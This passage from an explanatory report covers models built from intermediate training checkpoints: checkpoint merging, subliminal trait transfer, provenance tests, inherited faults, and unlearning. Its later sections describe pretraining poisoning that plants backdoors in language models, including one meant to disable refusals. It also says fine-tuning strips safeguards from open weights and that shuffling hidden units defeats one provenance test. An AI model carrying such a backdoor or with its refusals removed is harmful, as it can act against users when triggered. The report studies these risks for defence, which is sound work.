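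That fits another of their results, in which they added the weight changes from OLMo 2 7B's complete post-training to M3. IFEval rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the official assistant's 75.6%, while GSM8K reached only 40.2%, compared with the assistant's 85.3%. Instruction following carried over to the earlier checkpoint, but most of the skill in mathematics did not. Adding the same changes to a very early checkpoint, which still scored at chance on MMLU, only made it worse.

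A poor match can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Adding a difference and then fine-tuning as usual beat ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K in all 20 combinations, by 0.5 to 6.9 points. M5, which the difference from M1 had harmed, recovered to 78.6%. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since the combined model has in effect trained on the same examples twice.

### Merging checkpoints of one run

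Checkpoints of a single run are the easiest models to merge, because they lie along one path. In *Maximizing Intermediate Checkpoint Value in LLM Pretraining with Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for mixing proportions that work better than a plain average. They score a few mixtures on held-out data, use Bayesian optimisation to predict which untried mixture is most promising, score that one, and repeat. They report that this improves pretraining with very little extra computation, and that the gains extend to other subject areas even though the search depends on one particular held-out dataset.

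Merging can also replace learning-rate decay. *WSM* shows why with a short calculation. Suppose a run at a constant rate saves a checkpoint θ₀ and then three more, and call the changes between them u₁, u₂ and u₃:

θ₁ = θ₀ + u₁

θ₂ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂

θ₃ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

The plain average of all four is:

θ₀ + ¾ · u₁ + ½ · u₂ + ¼ · u₃

The first change appears in three of the four checkpoints, so it keeps three quarters of its size, and the last appears in only one. The average therefore equals a model whose updates shrank steadily towards the end, as they do when the learning rate falls in a straight line. In general, if checkpoint j has the share c_j in the merge, the change u_i keeps the fraction

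w_i = c_i + c_(i+1) + … + c_k

where k is the last checkpoint. A developer can work backwards from any decay curve to the shares that imitate it. For the curve 1 − √x used in LLM-jp-4, the four checkpoints would need shares of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, from oldest to newest.

The river valley picture leads to the same result, because averaging cancels much of the scatter across the slopes. But the calculation treats the updates as fixed. In a real decay, the smaller steps lead the model to different weights, which changes the next updates, so a merge only approximates what decay would have produced.

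Merging lets a developer try several decay curves on the same saved checkpoints without further training. Outsiders with a few neighbouring pre-decay checkpoints, such as those of the larger K2-Horizon models, can also merge them into a base model that looks finished, and still branch from the originals. But merging can't supply the selected data that many developers keep for the decay.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

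Distillation can carry over more than the skills it is meant to teach. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
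3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

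They explained it by a shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that acquiring the preference changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J · d. One training step towards the teacher's outputs, at learning rate η, changes the student's weights by:

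η · Jᵀ · J · d

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

d · (η · Jᵀ · J · d) = η · ‖J · d‖²

This can't be negative, so learning to continue lists like the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, even though the lists aren't about cats. The argument holds only if both models have the same J, and models with unrelated weights would have different ones.

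Researchers disagree about whether a student must share the teacher's starting point to pick up its preferences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it must. On this view, a preference slightly shifts the numbers the teacher generates in an effectively random way, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure can link the shift back to the preference.

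Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose training histories they could control, mostly Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with one billion. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how much stronger those students' preference typically was than their controls'.

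| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
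| OLMo: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance. Preferences passed even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, so a shared start is not necessary. But the effect was by far the strongest when teacher and student came from the same finished model. Sharing only the random starting weights also helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Two models that branched off from one trained checkpoint share much more than random starting weights, so the effect for them probably falls between the first two rows of each group.

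Tang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of a single run against each other, trying every combination of teacher and student among 13 Pythia checkpoints between step 75,000 and the final step, 143,000. Transfer was weak when both teacher and student came from the earlier part of this range and strong when both came from the later part. Fine-tuning gave even the early teachers an almost perfect preference for the chosen animal, so a failure to acquire it doesn't explain the weak transfer.

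A simple formula fits the transfer results across the whole grid. It gives each checkpoint one score for how well it teaches and another for how well it learns, then multiplies the teacher's teaching score by the student's learning score and corrects for how close the two checkpoints are. Across 13 such grids, the formula explained 90 to 97% of the variation in held-out results. The two abilities develop at different times. The checkpoint at step 85,000, for example, passed its preference on to later checkpoints better than it picked one up from them. A developer therefore can't conclude that a checkpoint is safe to use with others just because it showed no effect as its own teacher.

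An early branch point offers some protection against transfer when the training data consists of number lists, but much less in on-policy distillation, another common method. In on-policy distillation, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. Tang and colleagues found transfer with this method by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through the run. They had removed text that mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the entire vocabulary, including the animal's name. Removing animal names from the training signal as well reduced transfer sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

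Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called rank. The effect was weak at low and high ranks, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it named them in 13%, close to the 9% of an untouched model.

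Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all of Pythia's weights, so the effect can't be only a product of LoRA. But the two teams used very different models, and in larger assistants the effect may well be as fragile as Nief and colleagues say. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student also got worse at predicting text. Both teams mostly studied harmless preferences for animals. Still, the experiments show that a developer can't rule out transfer by searching the training text for a trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced Pythia's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference.

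### Testing the weights for a shared origin

Models built from the same checkpoint keep their hidden units in the same order, which makes averaging possible and can also be used to detect that the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses this shared order in a statistical test of whether two models with the same architecture were trained independently. The test needs both sets of weights but no training data.

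The test takes one layer from each model and compares every hidden unit in the first with every unit in the second, using the weights that lead into them. It then pairs the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are related, unit 1 will mostly pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they had separate random starts, the pairing is a random shuffle. With h units, and π(i) for the partner of unit i, the Spearman correlation measures how well the order survives:

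r = 1 − 6 · Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h · (h² − 1))

It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a random shuffle. The test turns r into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well:

t = r · √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

p = probability that a t-distributed variable with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds t

Finally it combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tester who treats every pair below 0.01 as related will therefore wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, whatever data the models trained on. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, is descended from Llama 2 and had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of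 the number used to train Llama 2. The team also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. The test on their weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so sharing training data did not make them appear related.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. A second version withstands shuffling. In many language models, two weight matrices feed the same hidden units, so any shuffle has to reorder both in the same way. The test pairs the two models' hidden units twice, once by the activity from each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. Its output is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs and was practically zero for every related pair. It stayed very small even after the team retrained individual layers from scratch.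 The test also works across architectures, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Neither version of the test can tell two checkpoints of the same run apart, because both check whether two models had separate random starts, and checkpoints of one run always share the same start. The size of the p-value doesn't help, because it was about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, for both lightly fine-tuned models and Llemma. An investigator could instead measure the distance from the derived model's weights to those of each published checkpoint and take the nearest as the likely parent. This should work after light fine-tuning, but long training moves the weights so far that neighbouring checkpoints may be almost equally distant.

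The weight test also fails to detect when one model was distilled from another. It classifies a student that started from its own random weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if the student learned everything from the teacher's answers.

### Testing a model by its outputs

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for a different trace, the order of the training data. A language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier. If a developer shuffled the data before training, only models from that run should remember its later text better.

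The tester needs a sample of the original training passages and the step at which each one appeared. The suspect model has to supply the probability it assigns to each passage. The statistic is the rank correlation between probability and position in the run. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so the test works better if the tester first divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model:

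statistic = rank correlation of log(p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)) with the training step of x

The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages to detect it. For small correlations, t is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives t = 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

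As with the weight test, the tester sets the exact rate of false alarms. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The test most clearly missed three small Pythia descendants that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works when the suspect model returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from its answers. It also showed that one Pythia model, documented as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, had almost certainly been trained on the version with them.

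This test could in principle locate a branch point, which the weight test can't. Suppose a derived model branched off at step 60,000 of a run with 143,000 steps. Its probabilities may still show traces of the order of the batches before that step, but they should show none for the later batches, which it never trained on. Testing successive stretches of the run would then narrow down where the model branched off. But old traces fade. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after 544 billion further tokens, but they needed 64 million tokens of queries, compared with five million for the fine-tuned OLMo models. A missing trace may therefore mean that the model branched off earlier, or only that the tester used too few queries.

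It is harder to identify a model from already published text, such as social media posts. One method counts how often eight-token sequences from the text appear in each training batch and checks whether later batches match more often. For the Pythia checkpoint at the end of the indexed data, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19 million. For the final model, trained for 43,000 more steps, it was still 0.29 with 19 million tokens.

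A second method needs far less text but requires some retraining. The tester goes back to an intermediate checkpoint, repeats the last part of the run several times with the data in a different order each time, and checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. Ai2 had already produced suitable copies, because it finished OLMo 2 three times from the same point, each time with a different shuffle of the same 50 billion tokens. Using 640 tokens of text from one of these copies, Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained a median p-value of 0.006 for the models with one billion weights and 0.001 for those with seven billion. So outputs alone can separate two models that share about 99% of their pretraining, though not in every case. For the larger models, a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06, partly because there were only two other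 copies for comparison.

Both methods require the order of the training data, which few developers publish. A company can run the tests privately on its own records, but others would have to trust the result it reports. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the developer disclose the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that anyone can repeat the test on that part.

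## Which data and which hidden faults does the derived model inherit?

A derived model inherits faults the same way it inherits skills. If the parent had acquired a fault by the branch point, the derived model starts with it and misses any correction made later in the parent's run. Further training can weaken an inherited fault, but how much depends on the kind of fault and how long the derived model trains.

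### A faulty batch in a ten-trillion-token run

Suppose a developer is training a model on ten trillion tokens. At three trillion, the developer adds a batch of web pages, some of which give wrong doses for common medicines. The developer notices at six trillion and removes the pages. Three companies start their own models from this run's checkpoints at two, five and eight trillion tokens.

Deleting the pages from the data doesn't change the weights. The developer can continue from six trillion tokens and hope that clean text will weaken the errors, or retrain from the checkpoint at three trillion. Retraining brings the total to 13 trillion tokens, 30% more than planned.

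| Branch point | If the developer carries on from 6 trillion | If the developer goes back to 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | No faulty pages | No faulty pages |
| 5 trillion | Faulty pages right up to the branch point | The same, unless the company waits for the second pass |
| 8 trillion | All the faulty pages, then 2 trillion tokens of clean text | No faulty pages |

The model branched at two trillion tokens does not inherit the errors, but it lacks eight trillion tokens of other training. It can still pick up the errors later if the company continues training on the developer's original data or replays a sample of it to prevent forgetting.

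If the developer carries on, the model branched at five trillion tokens may well be worse than the one branched at eight. The earlier checkpoint had trained on fewer of the faulty pages but was still training on them at the branch point, while the later one had trained for another two trillion tokens after the last of them, which could have reduced their effect. The company that branched at five trillion could get the same benefit from a long run on its own clean text, but a short fine-tuning run would probably not be enough. If the developer goes back, there will be two different checkpoints at five trillion tokens, one faulty and one clean, so a company needs to know which training pass its copy came from.

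### Facts and the cutoff date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text it trained on. An intermediate checkpoint doesn't always have an earlier cutoff than the finished model. If the developer shuffled all the data before the run, a checkpoint at two trillion tokens has trained on less text, but from the same range of dates. If the developer added recent pages late in the run, a checkpoint saved before then has an earlier cutoff. The date on the finished model's card may therefore be wrong for a model derived from an intermediate checkpoint. Further training moves the cutoff forward only for the subjects that the new data covers.

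Facts that appear only a few times fade quickly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tested this on three published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, at 168 billion, 494 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers inserted passages with new facts, continued training, and tracked how much of the initial gain the model kept. When they repeated the same passage, the two later checkpoints lost about a quarter of the gain in word-for-word recall each time further training grew tenfold. At that rate, the gain would disappear after roughly 40 billion tokens for the middle checkpoint and 60 billion for the last. Other tests, such as combining the new facts with each other, gave estimates between about 13 and 54 billion tokens.

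The earliest checkpoint lost its gain at half that rate, so the gain would reach zero only beyond four trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates very far from a single measure, so it is weak evidence that early checkpoints retain information better.

A finished model retains most facts because the training data keeps repeating them. In the example, the model should gradually forget a wrong dose that appears only in the faulty pages once those pages are removed, and forget it faster if later text gives the right dose. It would retain an error that many other websites have copied.

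### Memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if, given the beginning, it reproduces the rest word for word. This matters when the passage is private or under copyright. Memorisation increases during training, as *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) shows for the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. This seems to favour branching from an early checkpoint.

However, a model learns much of a passage before it can reproduce all of it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counted how many individual tokens of a passage Pythia could reproduce. By this measure, much of the memorisation happened before step 20,000, in the first 14% of the run. A checkpoint that can reproduce most of a passage can therefore still pass a memorisation test that counts only complete reproduction.

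Even if the parent model passes a test for leaked personal data, models derived from it may still leak such data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses through training. Models reproduced some addresses, stopped reproducing them, and then reproduced them again at later checkpoints. Some addresses first appeared in a model's output after a step in which it had trained on other text. A company that tests the parent should repeat the test on its own finished model.

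How well a model remembers a passage depends partly on when the passage appeared in training. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data with test passages inserted at chosen stages. At the end of training, models that saw the passages only early remembered them less well than models that saw them only late. For passages inserted 256 times, memorisation rose with each copy, peaked when the copies stopped and then declined.

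A single copy leaves a much fainter trace, though it may be enough to show that a document was in the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted single copies into OLMo 2 runs that continued for up to 45 billion more tokens. In the finished model, copies inserted early in the run were about as detectable as those inserted much later, so judging by that model alone, the traces did not seem to fade.

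In the saved checkpoints, copies of a document seen early in training left a stronger trace at first, but at most 21% of it survived to the end, compared with up to 82% for copies seen late. These two effects happened to cancel out in the finished model, and the researchers warn that they would not under a different learning-rate schedule. A model that branches off soon after its parent trained on a document may therefore reveal more about that document than the finished model does.

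### Leaked test questions

Developers often find questions from public benchmarks in their training data, and training on these questions can make a model look better than it is. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how long this advantage lasts. They took an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo-7B, trained it four times on the questions from four benchmarks, and then continued pretraining on ordinary text.

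The leak raised scores by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps, which made up 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, while those on HellaSwag and PIQA were still about two points higher. The larger model has 5.9 times as many weights as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much, so the two forgot at the same pace relative to their size.

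In a model with 124 million weights, even questions repeated 144 times lost their effect after enough training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which most of the effect disappeared, but questions repeated 144 times kept a small, statistically significant advantage. The researchers suspect that these questions were easier.

New text is important for this kind of forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues trained their small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, so it is poorly suited to removing the effect of an inherited leak. A company that starts from a checkpoint saved shortly after a leak and only fine-tunes it may report inflated scores, even if the finished parent model's scores are accurate.

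Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. (It has nothing to do with learning-rate decay.) With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ before adding the new update. After T more steps, the share of an old update that remains in the weights is:

(1 − η₁λ) · (1 − η₂λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ e^(−λ · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

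Bordt and colleagues found in their experiments that models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts, so they treat it as a cautious estimate for runs that are too expensive to repeat. By this estimate, by the end of training OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its run, and Meta's Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the first 10%.

The formula also gives a rough answer for the branch at eight trillion tokens, two trillion after the developer removed the faulty pages. This example assumes a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. At four million tokens per step, two trillion tokens take 500,000 steps, and practically nothing of the old updates remains. At 100 million tokens per step, as in Trinity Large's early training, they take only 20,000 steps, and 55% remains. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 leaves 99%.

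These figures are only a guide. The formula leaves out how old data influences the direction of all later training. Bordt and colleagues tested forgetting only on benchmark questions, and they warn against applying their results to privacy because models may forget unique strings, such as passwords, differently.

### Social bias

Later data can reverse a bias that a model has already learned. *Pythia* describes an experiment that repeated the last part of pretraining from a late checkpoint, with a different balance of male and female pronouns in the text. The models were then tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotypical reading to favouring the opposite one. A model that branched off before such a correction doesn't inherit it.

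Post-training can also add bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared the published stages of Olmo 3 7B. Total measured bias rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferred answers, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. More than half of the pretrained model's bias was what the paper calls deep bias. The amount of deep bias hardly changed in later stages, so nearly all of the increase was shallow bias.

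*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints by having them write stories about invented people with a given job and education. When the prompt didn't specify the person's gender, each stage of post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. It chose women more often than American employment figures would predict, except in jobs held overwhelmingly by men.

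A company that starts from a checkpoint saved before post-training avoids the bias that the original developer's post-training adds. It still inherits the bias from pretraining, and its own post-training may add more. The two papers on Olmo 3 measure such different things that their results don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would be fairer overall.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Some faults are deliberate. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The result is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. A derived model can inherit a backdoor without its developer noticing, because both it and its parent behave normally without the trigger.

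In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted behaviour survives clean post-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned text. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after post-training: producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and preferring certain products or false claims. The last needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the subject. The fourth, a backdoor meant to disable the model's refusals, did not measurably survive. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the data.

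The threat from poisoned data may depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

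A model derived from an early checkpoint may sometimes avoid inheriting a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over a training run, a checkpoint taken 40% of the way through has trained on about 100 of them, which may be too few to create the backdoor. But the derived model could still acquire it by continuing to train on the same data.

An early checkpoint is not inherently more resistant to poisoning than a later one. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and gave each checkpoint the same amount of text poisoned to make the model switch from English to German. With the same learning rate, all three checkpoints learned this behaviour equally easily, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

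Continued pretraining on clean data removed the backdoor only slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before. Backdoors that had worked almost perfectly at the start faded at different speeds. The longer tests ran for at least 1,700 clean steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, so they don't show what would remain after trillions of tokens.

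Fine-tuning worked better in these experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor planted earlier in fine-tuning. In Pythia, 2,000 examples were enough, but those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. A company that doesn't know what it has inherited can't target its examples as precisely. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training.

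More recent evidence suggests that backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean post-training, and that it persisted more strongly in a model with 4 billion weights than in one with 0.6 billion.

The results differ partly because the planted behaviours differ. Ordinary post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which work directly against a backdoor that disables refusals, but little that would correct a strange response to a rare trigger. A company should therefore not rely on its own post-training to remove a fault that its examples do not address.

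Benchmarks don't help to find a backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with the clean original on eight standard tests, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point. If someone discovers the trigger, the developer can try it on each saved checkpoint to find out when the backdoor appeared and which branches are likely to have it.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

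A developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before the unwanted data entered training. How much training the developer must repeat depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. In the example, the developer repeats three trillion tokens of training, and would have had to repeat seven trillion if it had noticed the fault only at the end.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works well only if the unwanted data entered training at a known and fairly late point. If the developer shuffled the data, pages from one website are scattered over the whole run, and only the very first checkpoints are free of them. The developer also needs a record of which documents the model trained on at each step.

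Researchers have designed training procedures that reduce the computation needed to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known one in 2021. It divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Each model trains on its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before every new slice. To delete a record, the developer takes the one model that trained on it, returns to the checkpoint before the slice containing the record, and retrains from there without it. This is exact unlearning, because the retrained model has never trained on the deleted record.

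The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) examines how likely these requests are to affect every shard. With 20 equal shards, ten random deletions affect eight shards on average. With 100 deletions, there is an 89% chance that every shard needs some retraining. The method is also poorly suited to large language models, since each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the data.

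### Subtracting the influence of data

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, consider exact methods too expensive for large language models. They use an old checkpoint in a cheaper way, to estimate what the unwanted data did to the weights and then subtract it. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, has three steps:

1. Take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model trained on the unwanted documents.
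2. Fine-tune it on those documents alone, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is an estimate of their influence.
3. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the current model θ.

cleaned model = θ − α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α sets how much to subtract. To protect other knowledge, the developer can also fine-tune the old checkpoint on a sample of text worth keeping and add a multiple of the resulting weight change. The compute needed grows with the number of unwanted documents, not with the length of the original run. Unlike a restart, the method keeps most of what the model learned after the checkpoint.

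Rezaei and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 7B. They first trained the finished base model on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove what it had learned about 20 of them, using checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They used GPT-4o to identify which of several reference answers each response most resembled. Higher scores in the table are better, and the last row shows a model that never trained on the 20 authors.

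| Model | Forgot the 20 authors | Answered like the clean model | Kept the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Checkpoint at 2.2 trillion | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| Checkpoint at 3.7 trillion | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| Checkpoint just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| RMU, a method without old checkpoints | 92% | 8% | 94% |
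| Clean model | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A checkpoint from a few hundred billion tokens earlier worked about as well as the one just before the unwanted data. The checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens did clearly worse, especially at preserving knowledge about the other authors. RMU removed more of the unwanted knowledge while preserving more of the rest, but the resulting model often refused to answer questions about the deleted authors, which could itself reveal the deletion.

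Even the best results are far from those of the clean model. Matching its answers is a strict test, though, because the clean model has no information about the 20 authors, so its answers are guesses. The method did better at repairing false information. Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo on documents with errors about real people and other subjects, which lowered its accuracy on questions about those subjects from 49.8% to 37.6%. Subtraction raised it to 45.7% with the earliest checkpoint and 47.8% with the latest. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 44.3%, and the best version restored it to 64.0%.

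In these tests, the unwanted documents were the last thing the model trained on. The team also tested a one-billion-weight Llama model that had trained on about 20 million tokens of other text after those documents. Subtraction still worked with a checkpoint from before the unwanted documents, but less well with one from after them. In the faulty-batch example, the later text would amount to trillions of tokens, so the results for 20 million are weak evidence of how well subtraction would work there. The faulty pages would also be a much larger set than 20 authors, so subtracting them would take more computation.

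### Why a repair does not reach existing descendants

A derived model has its own copy of the weights, so nothing the developer does to the original changes it. If the developer goes back to three trillion tokens and retrains, it gets a clean model, but the model already released by the company that branched at five trillion still gives the wrong doses. Similarly, when a developer removes someone's personal data on request, the copies that others made earlier still contain it.

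The company can restart from a clean checkpoint. This takes little compute if it only fine-tuned the model, but a company that trained for as long as DeepSeek did for its coding model would have to repeat training on six trillion tokens.

The company could also try to copy the repair by adding the difference between the repaired and faulty parents' weights to its own model's weights. Lin and colleagues copied fine-tuning between checkpoints this way, which worked for close neighbours but did harm when the checkpoints came from different training stages. The method might work for a small correction, such as a subtraction, if the company's model is still close to its parent. It is unlikely to work if the developer retrained on trillions of tokens, because the difference would then contain much more than the repair.

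Alternatively, the company can apply Model State Arithmetic to its own model. It needs the unwanted documents and a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them. If the documents are private, the developer may be unable to share them, and sharing them would spread the data that someone wanted deleted.

Models distilled from the faulty model are even harder to repair. They may have learned the wrong doses from its answers, or picked up a trait from data that never mentions it, as in the subliminal-learning experiments. If they started from different weights, the developer's repair can't simply be added to their weights. Whoever made a derived model also has to learn about the fault before they can repair it, but a developer who lets anyone download a checkpoint usually doesn't know who has built on it.

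## Does safe or unsafe behaviour carry over to the derived model?

A derived model inherits safe behaviour the same way it inherits skills and faults. Most developers train a model to refuse harmful requests only in post-training, so a model built from an earlier checkpoint does not inherit that behaviour. Some developers now add safety measures to pretraining, and what a derived model inherits from those depends on when they began relative to the checkpoint. Checkpoints from the middle of post-training are the hardest to judge, because their behaviour can still change a great deal before release.

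### Parents that never had safety training

Arcee AI describes TrueBase, a checkpoint saved after ten trillion tokens of training, as coming "without any pre-baked alignment", meaning it has not been trained to behave as its developer intends, for example by declining to help with a crime. Arcee AI warns in the model card that TrueBase may behave in raw or unstable ways and that fine-tuning it takes substantial compute and expertise. Developers who want a model built on TrueBase to refuse requests reliably have to train it to do so.

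VentureBeat argues that companies in regulated industries could audit TrueBase and align it to their own rules, without inheriting the biases and formatting habits of a general chat assistant. For example, a bank might want a model that discusses money laundering in detail with its investigators. A general assistant could refuse to do this, but a bank starting from TrueBase would have no such refusals to undo.

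The argument about audits is weaker, because an auditor with the weights can test how the model behaves but can't tell from them which documents it was trained on. TrueBase also has whatever biases it picked up from ten trillion tokens of text. Ai2, EleutherAI and LLM360 publish base models and checkpoints, which VentureBeat overlooks in claiming that nearly every other open release has already gone through instruction tuning.

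Someone with bad intentions gains little from TrueBase that they couldn't get from the finished Base, which Arcee also published. Base is more capable and has had no safety training either. Misusing TrueBase doesn't require getting around refusals, but refusals are a weak barrier in any model whose weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer.

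A more practical problem is that the derived model's maker becomes responsible for safety training and may not realise it. Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes TrueBase on questions and answers about its own procedures. Nothing in that data teaches the model to decline when someone asks for a lethal dose, so it may well answer. If the supplier had started from an assistant with safety training, the model would already have refused some harmful requests, though fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken those refusals.

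### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning about biological weapons in the first place. They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. They had a language model draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. A training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data, which settled the matter for about 92% of the documents.
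2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that it judged to be about the unwanted subjects.

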